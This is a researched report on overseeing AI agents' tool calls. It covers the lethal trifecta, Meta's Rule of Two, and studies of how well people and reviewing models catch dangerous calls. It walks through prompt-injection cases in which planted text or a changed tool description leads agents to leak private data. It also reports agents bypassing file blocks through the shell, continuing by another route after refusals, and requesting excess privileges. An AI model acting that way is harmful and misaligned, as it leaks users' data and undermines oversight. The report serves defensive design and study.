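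In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of practitioners doubted that agents always did what they claimed, and 73.9% said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand. Only 26.2% reported watching which files the agent reads. People seem to pay more attention to what an agent produces than to what it takes in, so they may notice a bad result without finding the tool output that caused it. These habits are self-reported, and 42.1% admitted that they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

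One practitioner in the study steps in whenever an agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes. The same rule works outside programming if the evidence comes from somewhere other than the agent's own account. A user can rerun the tests, check the sent mail folder, or compare the bank's payment records with the invoices the agent says it has paid.

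## Checking several calls that work together

A user can check every definition, input and output and still miss a harm that several calls cause together. Suppose an agent reads the user's payslips to plan a budget, opens a web page to look up tax rates, and then requests a page from another website. Each call suits the task, but if the tax page contained a planted instruction, the last request may send the payslips to whoever wrote that instruction.

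### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

The test applies to everything the agent can do, so an agent can fail it even when none of its tools is malicious or faulty. One server can also have all three capabilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read issues that anyone can file on a public project, read private projects, and propose code changes that exposed what it had read. Vendors usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the outgoing channel. But MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and vendors can't apply that fix to those combinations.

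Outgoing channels are easy to overlook because a tool can leak data even if it wasn't designed to send any. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison, 2026) collects several examples. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram showed that the agent in Notion, a note-taking app, could leak a client list through its web search tool, which accepted web addresses as well as search terms. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the user without approval, and an image in such an email could leak data when the user opened the message.

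Checking every address can also fail if the check covers only one request at a time. In Claude's chat app, the tool for opening web pages accepted only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search, or found on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul found that a series of permitted visits could reveal the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opens.

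Willison advises people who combine tools to avoid the trifecta entirely. He thinks a product that detects 95% of prompt injections isn't good enough, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) cites an October 2025 test in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses. The developers of most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, and 99% of the time against spotlighting, the labeling technique that Microsoft uses.

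Models have improved a great deal since then. Trajectory Labs's attacks on Claude Code under automated review all failed, and Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar suggested that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied that a project's instructions could tell the agent to install a software package that steals data. He doubts that automated review could stop this, because installing the package looks like part of the task. Checking for the trifecta still seems worthwhile, even with a model that resists nearly every attack, because it shows which agents could leak private data after a single successful attack.

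### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Its name comes from a guideline for Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, that guideline has since 2019 let developers combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

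- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, Meta requires supervision by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check. The rule is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

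Meta illustrates the choice with an email agent and three other hypothetical agents.

| Property restricted | Email agent | Another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Reads mail only from trusted senders | An internal coding agent filters its material by author |
| Sensitive data | Works in a test environment without real mail | A research agent browses without saved logins |
| Changes and communication | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A travel agent asks before it books or pays |

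Willison welcomed the rule because it also covers changes of state, while the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that deletes files on an attacker's orders, for example, may leak nothing. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labeled every combination of two properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrustworthy text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data.

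Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that [B] includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without [B] can freely write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to the user's security, such as a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply resolves the logical problem, but the user must still decide which systems are sensitive. For instance, a company blog contains nothing private, yet an agent that can post there under the company's name could do real damage. The blog should probably count as sensitive under Ayzenberg's definition, but a user who thinks only of secrets would overlook it.

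Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. This gap is large because most of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected involved no attacker. An agent that never reads outside text can satisfy the rule and still delete a live database. Meta also warns that a design can fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it, and that some useful agents, such as unsupervised background processes, fit the rule poorly.

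### Microsoft's invoice example

In June 2026 Microsoft described how an attack could pass through three ordinary tools. It presented this as a pattern and named no victim, but said such techniques had appeared in 2026 against a growing range of business agents.

A finance team builds an agent to help analysts handle suppliers' invoices. The agent has a database server that holds the list of approved suppliers, an Outlook connector for email with them, and an outside MCP server that checks bank details. The team's service owner approves the outside server, but nobody does a separate security review.

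A developer then pushes an update to that server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description the model reads now includes an instruction to fetch the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them when the agent checks bank details, supposedly to detect fraud. In this setup, a changed description doesn't need new approval, so it takes effect at once.

When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent follows the hidden instruction. The outside server returns a plausible "validated" result and passes the invoice summary to the attacker. The analyst sees a normal answer, and the default settings may not raise an alert.

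| Point of review | What a reviewer would have seen | Could the check have stopped the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, at first approval | An ordinary description | No, because the instruction came later |
| Definition, after the update | The same name and summary, with a new instruction in the full description | Yes, if someone read the full text before it took effect |
| Input to the database | A request for 30 unpaid invoices after a question about one supplier | Yes, if the reviewer compared it with the question |
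| Output of the database | Genuine invoices | Only if the reviewer asked why the agent needed them |
| Input to the outside server | Bank details with an invoice summary attached | Yes, and this was the last chance |
| Output of the outside server | A plausible "validated" result | No, because the data had already left |

A permission check would have allowed all of this. The team had approved the tool, the database query used the analyst's own permissions, and the outside server was on the list of allowed destinations. If the analyst had been prompted only to approve a check of the supplier's bank details, the request would have looked harmless too. To spot the problem, the analyst needed to see the attached summary or know that the agent had just read 30 invoices.

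Checking this agent against either the trifecta or the Rule of Two would have flagged it before anyone changed the description, since it could read financial records, receive email from suppliers and send data to an outside company. It would have been flagged even without Outlook, because the outside server's description was text that an outsider could change and its input was a way to send data out. A team could easily miss both if it looked for untrusted content only in emails and web pages and thought of the server as a lookup service.

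Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to a tool's description as strictly as changes to the agent's instructions. It also suggests scanning inputs for sensitive data and requiring human approval when an agent accesses financial data or shares information externally. Many of the products it recommends are its own, but a team could apply the same checks with other software. A list of approved servers would not have been enough, because the outside server was already on it.

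### Parallel and scripted calls

A person who approves calls one at a time at least sees them in order. When an agent requests several calls at once, it writes all the inputs before it sees any output, so an email in that batch can't quote a file that the agent first opens in the same batch. An email that leaks the file is more likely to come in a later batch, when the reviewer may no longer remember what the agent read. One command can also combine several steps, and Anthropic's reviewing model treats commands joined on one line as a single action so it can judge what they do together.

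An automated reviewer, however, may not receive the full sequence of calls. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code itself sends a call for review, it leaves out earlier file reads and searches. If the agent has rewritten a confidential document in its own words, the reviewing model may have little evidence of where the text came from.

Parallel sessions are harder to follow because no single transcript covers them. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, says he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed. Suppose one session browses the web and saves notes in a shared folder, while another reads private files and can send email. Each session seems to satisfy the Rule of Two, but an instruction planted on a web page can reach the second session through the notes, so the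 reviewer has to count the notes as untrustworthy input.

A script can hide even more. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a manager asks which of 20 team members exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary calls, the model looks up each person's expenses and reads more than 2,000 items. With scripted calls, it writes one script that makes more than 20 calls, many in parallel, and adds up the results, and it receives only the names of the two or three people who overspent.

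This saves time and money. It also improves security, because text planted in an expense item doesn't reach the model unless the script passes it on. But the model can't notice errors in data it never reads. If one hotel charged in yen and the script added the figure as dollars, the model would receive the wrong name and no sign of the cause.

The harness can still monitor the tool calls inside the script. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains that the script pauses at each call while the developer's program runs the tool and returns the result. That program could ask a person before it runs the tool, but the person would have to answer within about four minutes, before the script stops waiting. Anthropic considers scripts a poor fit for tools that need immediate user feedback between calls.

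Some products review only the script. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code's Code Mode is on, the reviewing model checks the script once before it runs and doesn't check the calls inside it. Rules that deny calls or require the user's approval still apply, but the agent can write shell commands in forms they don't match.

Reading the script before it runs may not be enough, because the inputs to some calls can depend on outputs that don't exist yet. A script that emails everyone returned by a customer search could reach five people or 5,000. OpenAI's sample instructions for developers tell the model to keep actions with side effects out of scripts and to use direct calls where approval or judgment is needed. The model might not follow those instructions, so a harness that enforces the same division would be safer than instructions alone.

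### Delegated calls

When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the user may see only the original request and a final summary. In the subagent's context, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Anthropic points out that this makes the delegated task look fully authorized. If a user asks for a list of old files and the main agent tells a subagent to delete them, a reviewer who sees only the subagent's conversation will see that the deletion matches the subagent's instructions.

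Claude Code's reviewing model therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with the user's own words, and it can refuse the delegation. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then applies the same rules to the subagent's calls as to the main agent's, and ignores any permission mode in the subagent's settings. The reviewing model also checks messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them.

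The review of a subagent's finished work can only add a warning to its report. If the reviewing model is unavailable, the report arrives with a note to verify the work. Neither the warning nor the note can take back an email the subagent has already sent, so the checks before and during the work matter more for harm outside the conversation. Anthropic's post gives no separate error rates for the checks at delegation and return.

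Delegation can also spread the dangerous capabilities across several agents, so a reviewer has to count the capabilities of the main agent and its subagents together. Willison describes an attack on Google's code editor Antigravity that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in November 2025. A poisoned web page led the main agent to collect login credentials and code, then send them out through a browser subagent. Antigravity's file-reading tool blocked access to the protected credentials file, but the agent could read it through the shell. The browser could visit only approved sites, but these included a service that lets anyone record incoming requests.

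### A procedure for reviewing the tool set

The review can start with a list of every tool the agent and its subagents can use. For each tool, the reviewer asks whether it can read secrets, bring in outside content, or change or send something. Some common tools might look like this:

| Tool | Reads private data | Brings in outside content | Changes or sends something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Yes | Yes, from anyone who writes | Yes |
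| Web page reader | Only if logged in | Yes | Yes, through the addresses it requests |
| Read-only customer database | Yes | Yes, if customers can fill in fields | No |
| Outside lookup service | Usually not | Yes, through its description and output | Yes, through its input |
| Shell with network access | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The customer database is easy to misclassify as trusted because it belongs to the company. In 2025 Noma Security showed that text submitted as a sales lead through a public web form could reach Salesforce's agent when an employee asked about the lead, and that the agent could then leak other leads' email addresses. A useful test is whether a stranger could have written any of the text that the tool returns.

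Meta suggests that tools could one day declare which Rule of Two properties they have, so a harness could enforce the rule automatically. Like today's annotations, these declarations could be false, so the user would still have to check tools from unfamiliar publishers.

If the list contains all three properties, the reviewer should first try to remove one. Willison considers the outgoing channel the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing requests. It doesn't prevent planted text from distorting an answer. Because it also reduces functionality, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it mainly for people at elevated risk.

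An agent can leak data even when every site on its list of permitted destinations is reputable. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, limited outgoing traffic by default to certain sites, including Anthropic's own service. In January 2026 PromptArmor showed that an attacker could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. The reviewer should ask who could receive data through each permitted site, as well as who runs it.

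If a task needs all three properties, the user can split it between sessions. In Microsoft's example, one session could send a supplier's bank details to the outside server and return only "valid" or "not valid" to another session that reads invoices. The poisoned description would never reach the second session. The split fails if the sessions share memory or if one passes free text to the other, because either could carry planted instructions.

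An agent's capabilities can also be separated by time within a session. Meta describes an agent that first uses the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access but loses the ability to communicate. The switch must be one-way, because if the agent could communicate again later in the session, an instruction it had read on the web could make it send out internal data.

If neither option is practical, the harness should require approval for the call that completes the combination. In the invoice example, that means any call to the outside server after the agent has read the invoices. The approval prompt should show the full input and list what the agent has already read, since the input alone may look ordinary.

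Two of Anthropic's customers already apply a separate rule to communication. Evan Magnussen, a platform engineering manager at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he had set automated review not to approve messages to other people. Zhou lets automated review handle all his coding but checks each code review that Claude writes on his behalf before it goes to a colleague. Both seem to have chosen the rule because they want to speak for themselves, but it also means that a person checks what the agent sends out through that channel.

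The harness should also log calls so that someone can later reconstruct the sequence. For each call, the log needs the time, session, tool, definition version, full input and output, any approval, and the agent or script that started it. Anthropic's API gives each scripted call an identifier that links it to the script run that made it. The developer has to save the intermediate outputs separately, because they never enter the model's context.

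A log is most useful if a person or program checks it while the agent is in use. Microsoft recommends alerts for new destinations, additional inputs and unusual queries, and the invoice leak would have triggered the last two. OpenAI also advises companies to make agents' actions auditable. Because a full log contains the same private data as the calls, the agent should not be able to read or edit it. After a leak like the invoice one, the log would show when the description changed and which invoices the agent had sent since.

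## How well people check when they are asked

Many of the safeguards described so far end with a person reading a permission prompt and deciding whether to allow the call. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues analyzed in April 2026, 15 ask for approval while the agent works. A user who runs an agent in bypass mode can usually restore the prompts by changing one setting. The prompts are an effective check only if people read them and recognize dangerous calls, and several studies published in 2026 suggest that they often don't.

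### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's post on making automated review the default. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment, where they answered permission prompts as they worked. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

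Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many permission prompts. But the late group may also have contained more careless testers from the start, because someone who clicks through prompts quickly may reach the fiftieth sooner than someone who reads them. Anthropic's post doesn't explain how the study chose when to show the dangerous command, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

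Fatigue can't account for most of the misses, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in the session, when they had answered few prompts.

The setting may have made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, although they didn't know which behavior the study measured.

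The post also leaves out how often testers refused harmless commands. A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, so the miss rate alone doesn't show how well people told dangerous commands from harmless ones. The post doesn't break the result down by type of command either, so a reader can't tell whether people notice a mass deletion more often than a leaked password.

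Anthropic also sells the alternative to manual review, which is a good reason to want an independent repeat of the study. But the miss rate is so high that the conclusion could hold even if the study were heavily biased. If the artificial setting had halved the testers' success, people working on their own projects would still catch only about 27% of dangerous commands.

### What an approval rate can show

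In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the rate alone doesn't show this, because most prompts are for harmless commands that a careful user should approve.

Two users can approve the same share of prompts and differ greatly in how well they check. Suppose each receives 1,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous, and approves 97%. One reads everything, refuses all ten dangerous calls and refuses another 20 out of caution. The other refuses 30 at random and probably catches none of the ten. Telling them apart requires knowing which calls were dangerous, as was known in the 1,053-tester study.

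Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Users may have become less careful since then, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands that users should have refused.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude asks for approval. Users don't simply accept whatever the agent shows them, but they reject plans for many reasons besides danger. A plan may solve the wrong problem or use an approach the user dislikes, and the agent can revise it before doing any work. A high rejection rate may mean that users read plans more closely, that plans are more often wrong, or both.

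The approval rate also varies between products. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, cite a coding system called HULA, whose users approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated, which is much closer to routine approval than Claude Code's 61%.

### What practitioners report about their own habits

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests, letting them choose more than one answer. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. In addition, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate because people were judging themselves.

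The interviews that preceded the survey suggest why. One of the 18 interviewees complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. A third admitted to reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away.

In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% with requests they didn't expect. This is sensible, but it requires them to read enough of each request to notice that it is unusual. Someone who has begun to approve requests by habit may not notice.

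Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure and shouldn't count as a stable preference. This matters when a harness uses past decisions to predict what a user will allow. If the user approved 40 requests without reading them, the harness would learn to approve the next one from approvals that didn't reflect the user's judgment.

Refusing a call may not prevent what the user objected to, either. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out a whole approach, such as anything that needs their password, as well as a single action.

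In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) used a larger survey to study whether people who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions. In August and September 2026, they asked 203 developers about seven types of action, from reading secrets to running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share was highest for using the internet or outside tools (36%) and lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%).

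Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A company therefore can't assume that a developer who catches bugs in an agent's code will also catch a harmful command, since the command's effects may never appear in the code.

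Developers who knew about the risks didn't report reviewing more closely. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many requests they approve. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

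These habits are self-reported, and some may be reasonable. A developer who has seen the same test command 100 times doesn't need to study it again. The survey had no question about allow rules, so two developers who gave the same answer may have seen very different prompts. The results also can't show how many dangerous calls anyone missed.

Some of these developers may have shifted their attention to other forms of oversight. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they also oversaw agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%), and only 34%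 did so because it was about to run a risky command.

### People who supervised an everyday assistant

Yan had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount.

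Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Permission design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
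|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Rules written in advance gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

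Unlike the version in Claude Code, the automated review here couldn't block an action. The model could only allow it or send it to the participant. It sent all seven overreach actions to the participant, so a person approved every one that went ahead. The 14.5-point gap is therefore a difference between two groups of people answering prompts, and doesn't measure how well a model blocks overreach in a person's place.

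The rules gave so little protection mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant each time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every request to read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for these requests, perhaps because they couldn't know what requests would come.

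The "ask" rules alone don't explain the gap, since people in the first group also had to decide about each overreach action and approved far fewer. Part of the gap arises because participants who most disliked a kind of action could write "never" and receive no prompts about it, which left more lenient people to answer. But even if every overreach action that didn't reach a prompt counted as a refusal, the rule writers would have approved 54%, compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show this.

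People also approved actions they had said they would never allow. Before the task, participants answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a rule writer who had answered "never" to the matching question later received a prompt under an "ask" rule. They approved 24 of these prompts. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so feeling in control did not reliably indicate how well they were protected.

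### Why 59.6% and 13.6% can both be right

People who had to approve each of the assistant's actions blocked 59.6% of overreach, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. In Hossain and colleagues' study of prompt designs, some results fell between these two figures and others exceeded both, depending on what the prompt showed.

| | Anthropic | Hossain and colleagues | Yan, approval of each action |
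|---|---|---|---|
| What people were there to do | Coding work | Judge requests | Supervise an assistant |
| Prompts per person | Varied, over 50 for some | 12 | 18 |
| Requests they should have refused | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| What the prompt showed | A command | From a short description to a full account of the consequence | A plain description |
| Harmful requests caught | 13.6% | 45.0% to 75.8% | 59.6% |
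| Harmless requests refused | Not reported | 8.3% to 14.2% | 5.9% |

The participants in Yan's study had no other work. Their session took about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, and they should have refused more than a third of the actions. After two or three odd requests, they had reason to expect more. Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish and saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main risk when violations are rare.

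The two studies also measured different kinds of mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if it was harmless, and none of the seven actions would have destroyed a company's database. In the group that approved each action, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have welcomed the help. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of overreach.

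Yan's result shows that people catch far more than 13.6% when the prompts are few and plainly worded and supervision is their only job. But developers using coding agents usually work in conditions much closer to those in Anthropic's study, so its figure is probably the better guide to how well manual approval works for them. Yan's may be a better guide for someone who approves a few purchases and messages a day, although Yan's participants risked no money or data of their own.

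### What may improve the checking

None of these studies tested the obvious response to approval fatigue, showing fewer prompts, over a long session. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people review less closely as prompts accumulate, but leave testing this to future work. Yan's experiment partly tested the effect of fewer prompts, because its automated review cut the number from 18 to ten. Participants spent less time on decisions (120 seconds on average, compared with 142) but did not block more overreach. The session may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

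Showing users fewer prompts would also have a limited effect. If testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands at the start of a session, a harness that kept every user that fresh would still let most dangerous commands through. The prompts would also have to be easier to judge.

Hossain and colleagues tested prompts that make consequences visible. The fullest one more than halved the rate at which people missed harmful requests, which is the best evidence for any of the remedies. But when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people missed seven of 30 harmful requests whether the prompt stated the consequence or only logged the steps. The fuller prompts were also more tiring, raising participants' average workload score from 27.3 with the short description to 43.0.

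*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when people checked finished work. In the study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that made a check fail, but often missed those that produced no warning, and remained confident in their judgment. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A dangerous command also gives no warning before it runs, unless the prompt includes one.

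A better display can also mislead people. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in long lists of an agent's actions. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong, possibly because they trusted the green checkmarks it put next to some requirements that hadn't been met. Hossain and colleagues want a study in which some consequence statements are deliberately false, to find out whether reviewers notice.

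A user who reviews a plan before the agent starts reads one longer document instead of dozens of short prompts. Felder and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with 16 developers, who each reviewed one plan in the usual plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and one in Waypoint, a tool that lets users comment on individual assumptions and decisions. The developers made 83 separate requests and comments with Waypoint and 54 with plan mode, but review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 with plan mode. They felt more in control with Waypoint but did not score significantly better on a short quiz about the project and the plan.

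Many people don't read plans closely either. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer requested no changes and asked no questions. Felder and colleagues had interviewed ten practitioners before the sessions. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or skipped past them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people who used agents for tasks such as booking flights, found that plausible plans easily led users to misplace their trust.

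Even a well-reviewed plan doesn't show every call. Experienced developers sometimes treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). But Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents frequently departed from their plans. Neither experiment on plans tested how many people would catch a planted dangerous command. There is good evidence that plan review helps people correct what the agent is trying to do, but much weaker evidence that it protects against a harmful call the plan never mentioned.

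The remaining idea is to interrupt people only before actions where a mistake would have serious consequences. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this with 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?*. Their method compares the time a check takes with the time the user would lose by finding a mistake later, correcting it and redoing the steps that followed. It then places checks where they should save the most time overall. Tasks took 13.54% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

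That study measured time and preference, and the harm in it was minutes of repeated work, not lost data or leaked secrets. None of these studies tested whether people catch more dangerous calls when prompts appear only before high-stakes actions. It seems likely, because prompts would be rarer and more often worth refusing. A company could test this as the 1,053-tester study did, by occasionally replacing a prompt's text with a dangerous command that never runs. It would also need to count how often its staff refuse harmless calls, since a reviewer who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

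## How well a model checks in a person's place

In the study where 13.6% of testers refused a planted dangerous command, the model that reviews calls in Claude Code blocked 89% of the same commands, according to Anthropic. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that it allowed, so a harness that used both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the model alone. The model did as well late in a session as early on.

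Other tests of Claude Code's automated review have found miss rates from under 6% to 81%. Much of the difference comes from which calls the model reviews and whether the user's request makes clear what the agent may act on.

### Which calls auto mode reviews

In auto mode, Claude Code decides many calls by fixed rules, without sending them to the reviewing model. It first applies the user's allow and deny rules. It then lets the agent read files, search, and edit files in the project folder without review, with two exceptions. Edits to certain protected files go to the model, and the first read outside the folder prompts the user. Anthropic exempted project edits because users can review them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files outside the project folder normally go to the model.

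Anthropic gives the model the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier calls, but not tool outputs or the agent's explanations. It also tried giving the model only the calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous calls, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for because its input didn't include the request. Anthropic has since added to the input a few facts that the harness can look up itself. For example, before a command that would discard uncommitted changes (edits not yet recorded in version control), the harness checks whether there are any and passes the result to the model.

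Anthropic's instructions to the model list what to block, such as mass deletion in cloud storage, and exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares. The model checks each call against the blocks, then the exceptions, and then what the user has authorized. By default, only the project folder and the remote copies already linked to it count as trusted, so a company has to add any other internal systems it wants agents to use freely. A user's approval can't clear every block. For example, to send secrets to an outside address, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

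The review has two passes. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. The call runs if the model clears it. Otherwise, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. This saves time and money because most calls need only the quick answer.

The second pass also makes the review more lenient. In Anthropic's launch tests, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second pass also let through some dangerous calls that the first had stopped, which raised the miss rate on real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

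When the reviewing model blocks a call, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The reviewing model blocked the call because the role gave far more access than requested.

The user sees a notification and can let the agent retry the blocked action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts, according to Anthropic's documentation. An unattended script usually has nobody to prompt, so the blocked call doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. Claude Code also blocks a call if the review produces no verdict.

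Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for one business plan, announced in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default on every plan, in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code. Scripted runs still start with manual approval, as do interactive sessions in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Users and administrators can also choose a different default. In late October, Anthropic began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans.

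### How Codex does it

Codex relies on its sandbox for most calls and reviews only those that need to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a second Codex agent that can run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that go to review | Most shell commands, web requests, outside tools and edits elsewhere | Calls that would otherwise need the user's approval, mainly to leave the sandbox |
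| Reviewer sees tool outputs | No | Yes |
| Reviewer sees the agent's messages | No | Yes, but not its hidden reasoning |
| After repeated blocks | Returns to permission prompts | Stops the current turn |
| Default | On | Off |

Codex's reviewer receives tool outputs, so it can check where a job number came from, but text planted in an output can also reach it. Codex stops the turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still deny it.

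OpenAI has been slower to make automated review the norm. In September 2026, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, *权限*, advised users to start with manual approval for most tasks. Desktop users had to enable automated review in the settings before they could select it.

In OpenAI's tests, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. The last figure drops to 90.2% if it includes attacks that delete or tamper with data, although the researchers considered most of those misses too minor to block. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 it reviewed. The agent found another way in four of those cases and asked the user in three, so the user answered three questions instead of 720.

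Trębacz and colleagues warn that their own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer. The agent's actions inside the sandbox also never reach the reviewer, so it wouldn't detect the agent deleting the wrong file in the user's project.

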